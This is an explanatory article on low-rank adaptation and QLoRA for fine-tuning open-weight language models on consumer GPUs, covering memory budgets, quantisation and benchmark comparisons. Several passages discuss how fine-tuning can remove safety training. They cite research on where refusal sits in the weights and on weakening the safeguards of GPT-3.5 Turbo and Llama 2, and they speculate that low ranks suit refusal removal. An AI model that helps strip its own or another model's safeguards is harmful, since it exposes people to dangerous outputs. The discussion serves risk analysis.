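# Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and fine-tuning open language models on consumer hardware: personalisation and its risks

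## What fine-tuning is and why it once needed a data centre

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every number in the model, which for a large model takes more memory than any home computer has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (2021) by Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft, instead trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model fixed. With LoRA, one person can fine-tune an openly published model on a single consumer graphics card, for example to make it write in that person's style or to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a review of the field, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) call LoRA the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

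### Weights, and where refusal sits

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities by passing the text through a series of layers, which multiply their input by matrices (rectangular tables) of numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, the largest model on which Hu and colleagues tried LoRA, has 175 billion weights. The models that people tune at home often have 7 or 8 billion.

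Developers set a model's weights by training it in stages. During pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but hasn't yet been trained to answer questions or to decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both. Developers fine-tune the model on sample answers, and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training.

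Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar, chemistry and arithmetic, and adds no separate component. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change the refusals too. A company may also put filters around a model, but those are separate programs.

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly refusal is mixed with a model's other behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five models from the Llama and Qwen families for directions in the weights that carried only safety, and found none. The directions that mattered most for safety also strengthened whatever the model learned next, whether school mathematics or harmful answers. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of four parts mathematics to one part harmful material and removed the suspect directions from the resulting change in the weights,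 harmfulness fell, but so did skill at mathematics.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found evidence that refusal is more localised. In each of two pairs of similarly designed models, they copied selected weight matrices from a safety-trained model into one without safety training. In one pair, copying the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, made the model refuse 10 of 30 harmful prompts from one test set. Copying the feed-forward matrices, which process each token's position separately, made it refuse 27. The feed-forward transplant also made it refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts. These tests were small and used prompts chosen because the two models disagreed about them. The results also conflict less than they seem to with the work of Ponkshe and colleagues, since refusal could sit mostly in certain matrices that also serve many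 other functions.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives some evidence that the change is shallow in another sense. In Llama and Gemma models, safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of an answer, where phrases such as "I cannot" appear. If a refusal depends largely on its opening words, that would help to explain why a little further training can undo it.

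### One step of fine-tuning

Suppose the owner of a bakery wants a model to answer customers' emails the way she does. Her training examples are old emails, each paired with the reply she sent. At the start of each fine-tuning step, the program runs an email and its reply through the model and records the probability the model gave to each token in the reply, given the text before it.

Those probabilities then yield a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model did. For an email $x$ and a reply with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the usual loss is

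$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the reply before position $t$. If she wrote "Warmly" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.02, the word adds about 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would add 0.7, and at certainty nothing.

Next comes the gradient. For every weight, the program works out how much the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly, going backwards from the loss through the layers. A piece of software called an optimiser then uses the gradient to move each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Adam, the one Hu and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for each weight $w$: one of its recent gradients $g$ and one of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

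$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants just below 1, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign changes steadily, while one whose gradient keeps switching sign hardly changes. The program then repeats the procedure with the next few emails, often thousands of times. It does the same arithmetic whether the replies in the training set are polite refusals or instructions for something dangerous.

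Training has to keep four things in memory: the weights, the gradient (one number for every weight being trained), the optimiser state (for Adam, at least two more numbers per trained weight) and the activations. The activations are the intermediate results of the prediction, which the program needs again when it works backwards. Among the quantities that grow with the number of weights, the optimiser state usually takes the most room, as *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, points out. The activations grow with the amount of text in each step. For a model with a billion weights, *A Memory Efficient Randomized Subspace Optimization Method for Training Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the optimiser state takes a substantial share of memory when each step covers few examples, and that activations take nearly all of it when each step covers many. Someone short of memory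 can therefore shrink the activations by feeding in fewer examples at a time, but the gradient and the optimiser state will stay the same size.

The processor reads and rewrites these numbers constantly, so training software normally keeps them in fast memory on the same device. On a graphics processing unit (GPU), this memory is called VRAM, and its size usually decides what a person can train at home. Li and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 GB, while a large consumer card has 24 GB. Models above 100 billion parameters need terabytes, which in practice has meant connecting many GPUs in a data centre. This is the usual practice rather than a strict requirement, since *MegaTrain* (2026) describes full training of models with over 100 billion parameters on a single GPU.

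### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

The bakery's owner can also get better replies through prompting, which most people should probably try before any training. She can write instructions at the top of each request ("two short paragraphs, never promise delivery before ten") and paste in a few of her old emails as samples. Prompting works immediately, but only for that request, and it uses up part of the limited amount of text the model can take in.

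She can also set up retrieval, in which a separate program searches her documents and pastes the relevant page into the request. Retrieval suits facts that change. When the price of a rye loaf goes up, she edits the price list, and the next reply includes the new price.

Fine-tuning on several hundred of her old replies changes the model's weights, so it keeps writing in her manner without being instructed to. It would be a clumsy way to teach the model the price of rye bread, since every price change would require more training. Developers can also combine the methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them using continual fine-tuning alongside external databases of recent facts to keep a model current without repeating pretraining.

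Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 performed fairly well on new tasks when given a few examples in the prompt, and much better after fine-tuning. Newer models follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so the advantage of fine-tuning is probably smaller now for everyday work. For safety, the lasting change to the model matters more than the gain in quality. A user who gets past a model's refusals by prompting has to find a prompt that works and use it each time, whereas a model whose weights have been altered to remove refusals complies with plain requests from anyone who has a copy.

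### What an open-weight release hands over

Fine-tuning requires some access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models open source, though most developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. A closed model's weights stay on the company's machines, and users send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model).

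Anyone who downloads a model can run it offline and keep private documents on their own computer. They can also alter the model, share the altered copy, and leave off any filters the developer supplied with the weights.

A developer cannot recall a model once it has released the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month according to the paper. A website that hosts the files can delete them, which stops many casual users, but existing copies still work.

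Monitoring and repair are also harder with open models. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts and install a fix for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public.

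Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, through such a service, and of the open-weight Llama 2. It argues that restricting downloads does not fix the more fundamental weakness. This seems right about the models, since in both kinds the refusals depend on weights that further training can change. But the argument overlooks the control a company keeps over its own service. The company can inspect the examples a customer uploads, reject the job, or withdraw the finished model, and nobody can do this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy on their own computer.

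Someone who has a model's file may still be unable to train it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models still require substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced groups. In 2021 the same obstacle kept individuals from fully fine-tuning models that now count as small.

### Cheaper methods before LoRA

By then researchers had been looking for alternatives to full fine-tuning for some years, partly because it needed so much memory and partly because each newly tuned model was another complete copy to store. Two families of methods were prominent when Hu and colleagues wrote their paper, and both freeze the original weights.

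Adapter layers, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2019, are small new layers inserted between the existing ones. Only the new layers receive training. Each squeezes the data down to a few dimensions and expands it again, so together they may hold less than 1% as many weights as the model. (In later usage "adapter" often means the small file that LoRA training produces, which is a different thing.)

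Adapter layers slow the model down. A GPU is fast because it does many calculations at once, but layers have to run one after another, so even a tiny extra layer adds waiting time. Hu and colleagues timed this on a version of GPT-2. With one short input at a time, a pass through the model took 19.8 milliseconds without adapter layers, and 23.9 or 25.8 milliseconds with two different adapter designs, 21% and 30% slower. With 32 longer inputs processed together, the slowdown shrank to 2 or 3%. A chatbot at home handles one request at a time, so the larger figures apply to it, though a few milliseconds matter more to a company with heavy traffic than to a single user.

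Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang proposed in 2021, trains a short sequence of vectors instead of adding layers. The model's attention treats these vectors as though they came from text in front of the user's request. They work somewhat like a prompt, but they are learned in training and need not correspond to any words. They take up room that the request could have used. Hu and colleagues also found that the method was hard to train, and that giving it more trainable numbers sometimes made the results worse.

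Their broader complaint was that the more efficient methods often failed to match full fine-tuning in quality. Their own figures show a modest loss for adapter layers. On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests, full fine-tuning of the RoBERTa-large model averaged 88.9 points, while four adapter-layer versions averaged between 86.4 and 88.4. The full fine-tuning score came from earlier published work, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

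LoRA kept the frozen model and the small number of trained weights, but changed the form of those weights so that the user can merge them into the original matrices after training. This leaves no extra layer to run and keeps the whole input available.

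## How low-rank adaptation works and how much memory it saves

LoRA saves memory by writing the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two small matrices. This works only if the change has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, in the sense that adding up multiples of the other rows cannot produce them. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&6\\1&2&3\\3&6&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

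Every row on the left is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the matrix has rank 1, and the six numbers on the right are enough to rebuild all nine. If the bottom-right entry were 10 instead of 9, the rank would be 2. Rebuilding the matrix would then require a 3 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 3 matrix, which together hold 12 numbers, so storing the original nine would take less memory.

The method saves the most memory when a matrix is much larger than the rank of the change, and language models have very large matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 change to it needs a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. The two small matrices would hold as many numbers as the large one at rank 2,048.

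### The equation and its starting point

Hu and colleagues take a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and freeze it. Beside it they train a matrix $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and a matrix $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The layer then behaves as though its weights were

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For an input $x$, the program computes $Wx$ with the frozen matrix $W$ and adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. Multiplying by $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and multiplying by $B$ expands these to the length of $Wx$. Unlike the older adapter layers, this path runs alongside the frozen matrix and contains only multiplication, so the program can later merge $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and $W$ into a single matrix.

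Before training, $A$ holds small random numbers and $B$ holds only zeros. The product $BA$ is therefore zero, and the first step starts from exactly the original model. To see why both matrices can't start at zero, write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

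Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient of $A$ is zero on the first step. The gradient of $B$ is nonzero, so the first step changes $B$, and both matrices learn from then on. If both started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero.

Starting with a zero $A$ and a random $B$ would also leave the original model unchanged, but Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, found that this works less well on average. Their analysis, which treats the layers as extremely wide, suggests that starting with a zero $B$ allows larger training steps before the outputs become unstable. Setting one matrix to zero is conventional but not required. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports good results with random numbers in both. The model then starts out slightly different from the original, and training corrects the error if the random numbers are a suitable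 size.

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, while $\alpha$ sets its strength. Dividing by $r$ makes it easier to try different ranks. Doubling $r$ with $\alpha$ fixed doubles the number of terms in the product but halves the weight of each, so the step size may not need retuning. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and left it there, since with the Adam optimiser changing $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the step size. Other papers scale $BA$ differently. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) used rank 64 with $\alpha=16$, which multiplies $BA$ by a quarter, and *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) used rank 8 with the same $\alpha$, which multiplies it by 2.

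### Which matrices, and how large the file is

A layer of GPT-3 contains six large matrices. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what passes between them, and the output matrix combines the results. The other two form the feed-forward part. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices, in most experiments only on query and value, and froze the rest for simplicity. For a fixed number of trainable weights, they got better results by adapting two kinds of matrix at rank 4 than by adapting only the query matrix at rank 8. Li and colleagues note that users now choose which matrices to adapt. Dettmers and colleagues found that they had to adapt all the matrices to match full fine-tuning.

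GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its attention matrices measure 12,288 by 12,288. Rank 4 on the query and value matrices comes to

$$96 \times 2 \times (12{,}288 \times 4 + 4 \times 12{,}288) = 18{,}874{,}368$$

trained weights. At 2 bytes each they fill 38 MB, which Hu and colleagues give as roughly 35 MB. The full model, with 175 billion weights at 2 bytes, fills 350 GB. The file that holds the result of fine-tuning therefore shrinks about 10,000 times.

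The 10,000-fold reduction matters for storing or sharing the result, but for someone with a graphics card, the memory needed for training matters more. Hu and colleagues report that it fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, a little over threefold. This saving is far smaller because the frozen model still has to be in memory while the adapter trains.

After training, a user can compute $W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and save it in place of $W$. Anyone who kept $B$ and $A$ can subtract the same term to recover $W$, apart from rounding error, and then add a different adapter. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB stored as one base model and 100 adapters, compared with 35 TB as complete copies.

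The bakery's owner could keep one adapter for customers' emails and another for her newsletter, and load whichever she needs. An adapter does nothing without the base model whose matrices it changes. A company that serves many customers at once has a reason not to merge the two, because a merged model contains one adapter's change and cannot easily process requests for different adapters together. Merging also makes the change harder to see, because someone who receives only the merged file has to compare it with the original model to find what training changed.

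### Why a small change might be enough

Nothing in the algebra guarantees that a useful change to a model has low rank. Hu and colleagues took the idea from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, who asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning really needs. Their method trains a short list of $d$ numbers, $\theta^d$, and uses a fixed random projection $P$ to spread them over all $D$ weights of the model:

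$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d)$$

Here $\theta_0^D$ stands for the original weights. The researchers looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. For example, if a fully fine-tuned model answered 85% of questions correctly, the target would be 76.5%.

RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, needed only about 207 adjustable numbers for a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, and 774 for a similar task with a hundred times as many training examples. The smaller BERT-base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch, the number it needed fell steadily as pretraining went on. They concluded that a model learns general features during pretraining, and that a task can be described very briefly in terms of those features. The true minimum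 may be lower than these figures, because random projection is a crude way of searching for it.

These were classification tasks, though, in which the model picks one of a few labels, and 90% of the full score is a lenient target. Aghajanyan and colleagues also showed only that training a few numbers can be enough, which doesn't imply that a low-rank change is enough. Their random projection spreads a few hundred numbers over every matrix, and the resulting change to each matrix generally has full rank. Hu and colleagues present the sufficiency of low-rank changes as a hypothesis.

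"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" provides some evidence that a low rank is enough. It compares adapters trained for the same GPT-3 matrices at rank 8 and at rank 64. The two adapters largely agreed on the most important direction of change but not on most others, so much of what the extra rank added may have been noise. The paper also measures how strongly one original query matrix already acted along the directions that a rank-4 adapter changed. The matrix scored 0.32 along those directions, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own strongest ones. The adapter's change scored 6.91, about 21 times the original strength, so it seems to have amplified something already weakly present in the matrix. At rank 64 the amplification was only about twofold.

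Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of tuning a model for a language it had not seen in pretraining. There is also evidence against the broader hypothesis that full fine-tuning always makes low-rank changes. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA training. A low-rank change might still be enough, since many of the directions that full fine-tuning alters may not matter for the task.

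If small ranks work best when pretraining has already supplied the ability, they should suit the removal of refusals, because a model doesn't need new knowledge to stop declining requests. This is a prediction that only experiments can test.

### From 16 bytes a weight to 2

The usual memory estimate for full fine-tuning comes from *ZeRO*. For every weight, training stores the weight itself in 16 bits (2 bytes), its gradient in 16 bits (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy of the weight (4 bytes), and Adam's two running averages in 32 bits each (8 bytes in total). Training needs the 32-bit copy because a single step often changes a weight too little to register in 16 bits. The total is 16 bytes per weight, which matches the 128 GB rule of thumb for an 8-billion-weight model. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention.

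Published figures for full fine-tuning are often lower. Hu and colleagues report 1.2 TB for GPT-3, or about 7 bytes a weight. Mao and colleagues report about 60 GB for LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. That total includes activations, leaving about 8 bytes a weight for everything else. Figures this low suggest that the software kept everything in 16 bits or did without the precise copy. The amount of memory LoRA appears to save therefore depends partly on which version of full fine-tuning it is compared with.

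LoRA needs the full 16 bytes per weight only for the adapter. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each because they need no gradients, optimiser averages or higher-precision copy. In the LLaMA2-7B comparison, which used a 24 GB consumer card and one example at a time, LoRA cut about 25 GB of optimiser state and 14 GB of gradients, and added about 2 GB for the adapter and its activations. The total fell from about 60 GB to 23 GB, which only just fits on the card.

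Apart from activations, nearly all the remaining memory holds frozen weights. In an 8-billion-weight model, these take 16 GB at 16 bits each, however small the adapter. Because training never changes them, they may not need to be stored at that precision.

### QLoRA: a frozen model in 4 bits

Dettmers and colleagues stored the frozen weights in about 4 bits each and trained a 16-bit LoRA adapter on top. Programs for running models already used this kind of compression, called quantisation, but Dettmers and colleagues reported that existing methods failed during training.

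Four bits can represent only 16 values. The program therefore splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and finds the largest absolute value in each block. It divides the block's weights by that value, so that they all lie between −1 and 1, and rounds each result to the nearest of 16 fixed values. Then it stores a 4-bit code for each weight and the divisor for each block.

Suppose a block had only four weights: 0.02, −0.05, 0.01 and 0.08. Dividing by the largest weight, 0.08, gives 0.25, −0.625, 0.125 and 1. The nearest values in QLoRA's list are 0.246, −0.696, 0.161 and 1. Multiplying these by 0.08 gives roughly 0.020, −0.056, 0.013 and 0.080, which are close to the original weights. If the last weight had been 0.8, the program would have divided by 0.8 instead, and both 0.02 and 0.01 would have become zero. Small blocks limit this damage, since one unusually large weight can distort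 at most 63 others.

The 16 values make up a number format that Dettmers and colleagues named 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve, with many near zero and few far out, so evenly spaced values would waste some of the 16 on the extremes. NF4 places its values at points that divide a bell curve into roughly equal shares, then rescales them to run from −1 to 1. They are 0.08 to 0.09 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends. NF4 handles negative and positive numbers separately, which lets it include an exact zero. It doesn't need the weights to follow a bell curve perfectly. When the researchers tested the weights of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, 7.5% of its units failed a test for normality, against the 5% expected by chance.

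Later work has contradicted Dettmers and colleagues' claim that NF4 is information-theoretically optimal. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, pointed out that the best values for the 16 codes depend on the block size, because a larger block is likely to contain a larger maximum. NF4 doesn't use its codes equally often, and formats that do performed worse in Yoshida's tests. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) adds that equal use was the wrong goal, because the aim should be to keep the stored weights close to the originals. NF4 still works, and Dettmers and colleagues found it better than the ordinary 4-bit formats they tried.

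The divisors take space as well. A 32-bit divisor for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits a weight. QLoRA reduces this through double quantisation, which compresses the divisors themselves. It groups them in blocks of 256, subtracts their average, and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit number for each group. The overhead becomes

$$\frac{8}{64}+\frac{32}{64\times 256}\approx 0.127 \text{ bits}$$

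so each weight takes about 4.13 bits in all. On a model with 65 billion weights this saves about 3 GB.

During training, whenever the program needs a compressed matrix, it expands the 4-bit codes back to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the expanded copy. The gradient of the loss must pass back through each frozen layer to reach the adapters in earlier layers. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and the gradient at its output is $g$, the gradient at its input is $W^{\top}g$. The program can expand $W$ again to compute this, but it doesn't need a gradient for $W$ because only $A$ and $B$ are updated. Training requires tiny updates, which the 16-bit adapter can represent but a weight with only 16 possible values hardly could.

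Dettmers and colleagues also dealt with the brief peaks in memory use that occur when a batch contains an unusually long text. Their paged optimisers move Adam's running averages into the computer's ordinary memory when the graphics card runs out, and bring them back for the update. They reported no slowdown for a 65-billion-weight model trained in batches of 16, but gave no detailed measurements because such peaks are rare. Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, measured up to 25% faster training with a paged optimiser for a 1.5-billion-weight model on an 8 GB consumer card.

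QLoRA saves memory but runs more slowly because it has to expand the weights at every step. In Islam's tests, LoRA on a 16-bit base was 17% to 42% faster wherever it fitted on the card. QLoRA also complicates merging. Adding an adapter to a 4-bit matrix rarely produces numbers that match the 16 available values, so a user has to merge into a 16-bit copy or accept further rounding.

### The sum for an 8-billion-weight model

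Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each. Rank-16 adapters on all of them come to about 42 million weights, 0.5% of the model, and at 16 bytes each they need 0.7 GB for training. The whole sum, in gigabytes, looks like this:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit base | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 16 | 16 | 4.1 |
| Gradients for the base weights | 16 | 0 | 0 |
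| 32-bit copy of the base weights | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam's averages for the base weights | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter, with gradients and optimiser state | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Subtotal** | **128** | **16.7** | **4.8** |
| Activations, one text of 2,048 tokens | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| **Total** | **about 131** | **about 20** | **about 8** |

The activation figure is a rough estimate. It assumes checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. The stored results take about 0.5 GB. The scores that the model computes for each of its 128,000 possible tokens at every position, together with their gradients, take roughly another 2 GB. The remainder is working space.

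Lowering the rank saves little memory, only about 0.3 GB when going from 16 to 8. Dettmers and colleagues also found that adapters take up little memory. In a 7-billion-weight model they measured, the adapter took 26 MB and the base model 5,048 MB. They concluded that users could put adapters on more matrices without using much more memory.

That measured base is also larger than the calculated size of about 3.6 GB for 7 billion weights at 4.13 bits each, partly because software tends to leave some weights uncompressed. Islam's set-up, for instance, keeps the final matrix, which turns the model's results into scores for tokens, in 16 bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, this matrix and the matching input matrix together hold about a billion weights. Keeping both in 16 bits raises the QLoRA base from 4.1 GB to about 5.7 GB.

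*Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) finds that activations often take up the largest share of peak memory. They grow with the model's width and depth and with the amount of text. When Shi, Wei and colleagues tuned LLaMA2-7B with LoRA in *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025), gradients and optimiser state needed less than 1 GB, but activations needed as much as 64 GB in the largest configurations. They had to estimate the memory for some of these configurations because no consumer card could run them. Freezing a matrix means its inputs no longer have to be stored to compute its gradient, but the inputs to the non-linear steps between matrices still have to be kept.

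The main way to reduce the memory used by activations, apart from feeding in fewer examples at a time, is checkpointing. *ZeRO* gives the example of a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on 32 texts at a time, each about 1,000 tokens long. Checkpointing cuts its activations from about 60 GB to 8 GB but increases computation by a third.

The table leaves out some uses of memory. Programs set aside temporary space for calculations, and free memory can be split into pieces too small to use. In extreme cases with very large models, *ZeRO* recorded training runs that ran out of usable memory with more than 30% still free. Loading a model can also be an obstacle. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, reports that a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model takes up about 18 GB once compressed, but that converting it from 16 bits briefly takes about 80 GB of disk space and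 ordinary memory. A person with a suitable graphics card might fail at this stage because the computer has too little of either.

Islam measured how much memory fine-tuning uses in practice. Tuning Qwen2.5-7B on batches of six texts of up to 600 tokens peaked at 19.1 GiB with LoRA and 10.0 GiB with QLoRA (a GiB is 1.07 GB). For the 14-billion-weight version, the 16-bit weights alone took 27.5 GiB, more than a 24 GB card holds, while QLoRA peaked at 12.4 GiB. Islam ran these tests on a 32 GB data-centre card, so the results cover memory use, not speed on a home card. On a large consumer card, QLoRA is a convenience for models of around 7 billion weights and close to a requirement at 14 billion.

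The best-known QLoRA result is for a much larger model, LLaMA 65B. Dettmers and colleagues put full fine-tuning of this model at more than 780 GB, about 12 bytes a weight, and tuned it with QLoRA in less than 48 GB, on one professional card. Most of the saving comes from freezing the weights, since 65 billion frozen weights take 130 GB at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4.13 bits reduces that to about 34 GB, which leaves some room for the adapter and activations. The 33-billion-weight version slightly exceeded the memory of a 24 GB consumer card and depended on paging.

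By the same calculation, a model with a trillion weights would take about 516 GB at 4.13 bits per weight, before adding an adapter. The largest open-weight models therefore cannot be trained at home on a single card unless most of the model is kept in slower memory elsewhere.

### Equal memory, unequal results

A memory estimate can show whether a training run will fit, but not whether the tuned model will be any good. On Qwen2.5-7B, Islam compared QLoRA with a variant that differs only in how it scales $BA$. Both trained the same number of weights and peaked at 10.04 GiB, but QLoRA averaged 88.8% on eight sets of common-sense questions and the variant 87.1%. On a smaller model, the variant beat QLoRA at rank 8 but dropped to the level of guessing at rank 32, while its training loss still looked healthy. The bakery's owner could likewise have a run that fits and a loss that falls, and discover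 the problem only when she read the model's replies.

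## Experiments comparing low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning

In the first experiments, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. On the GLUE comprehension tests, Hu and colleagues got an average of 87.2 points from LoRA with the RoBERTa-base model and quoted 86.4 for full fine-tuning. With GPT-3, an adapter of 4.7 million weights scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning of all 175 billion weights. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, an adapter of the same size scored 91.7%, against 89.5% for full fine-tuning. Rank made little difference on the database task, where adapters on the query and value matrices did as well at rank 1 as at rank 64.

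These results probably overstate somewhat how well LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. On the sentence task, Hu and colleagues also trained only GPT-3's biases, a small set of constants that the model adds to its results, and scored 91.0%. Full fine-tuning can make every change that bias-only training can, so its lower score must come from how the training went. The settings may have been poor, or the model may have fitted the training examples too closely.

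Dettmers and colleagues found that the usual settings for full fine-tuning were badly tuned, and searched for better ones before making their comparison. With these settings, full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model beat adapters on the query and value matrices alone. Adapters on all the large matrices matched it, and changing the rank made no difference. QLoRA also matched full fine-tuning on T5 models of up to 3 billion weights. On the 11-billion-weight T5, QLoRA scored 60.9 against a published 62.0 for full fine-tuning, which the researchers did not rerun. On a general knowledge test with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion weights, they compared QLoRA only with 16-bit LoRA. The two averaged 53.1% and 53.0%, which shows that 4-bit storage did little harm but not how full fine-tuning would have done.

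### Harder tasks and more data

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, where its model, Llama-2-7B, had a lot to learn. In continued pretraining, the model trained on up to 20 billion tokens of raw programs or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it trained on questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, with up to 16 passes through the data. The researchers put adapters on all the large matrices, tried ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate (the step size in the update rule) for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They scored programming by running the model's answers to 164 problems against prepared tests, and mathematics by the share of school word problems it got right.

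| Best score | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming, instruction tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning widened as the training data grew. LoRA needed 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match full fine-tuning's score after 4 billion. In instruction tuning LoRA caught up, but for programming it did so only at rank 256, far above the usual ranks. After four passes through the programming questions, rank 16 had reached 35.8% and rank 64 had reached 41.7%. When the researchers allowed several attempts at each problem, full fine-tuning stayed ahead of rank 256 until the number of attempts reached 64. Mathematics needed a lower rank, perhaps because word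 problems in English are more like pretraining text.

Biderman and colleagues also tested a broad mixture of conversations and everyday tasks, which is closer to what most people would train on at home. On this data, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge. They recommended LoRA for instruction tuning and advised against it for continued pretraining.

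### Ranks from 1 to 512

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues, looked for a general rule behind these mixed results. The experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for step-by-step reasoning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and repeated every condition at many learning rates, so that a poorly chosen rate would not skew the comparison. They measured loss on the text instead of test scores because loss changes smoothly and is easier to compare across ranks.

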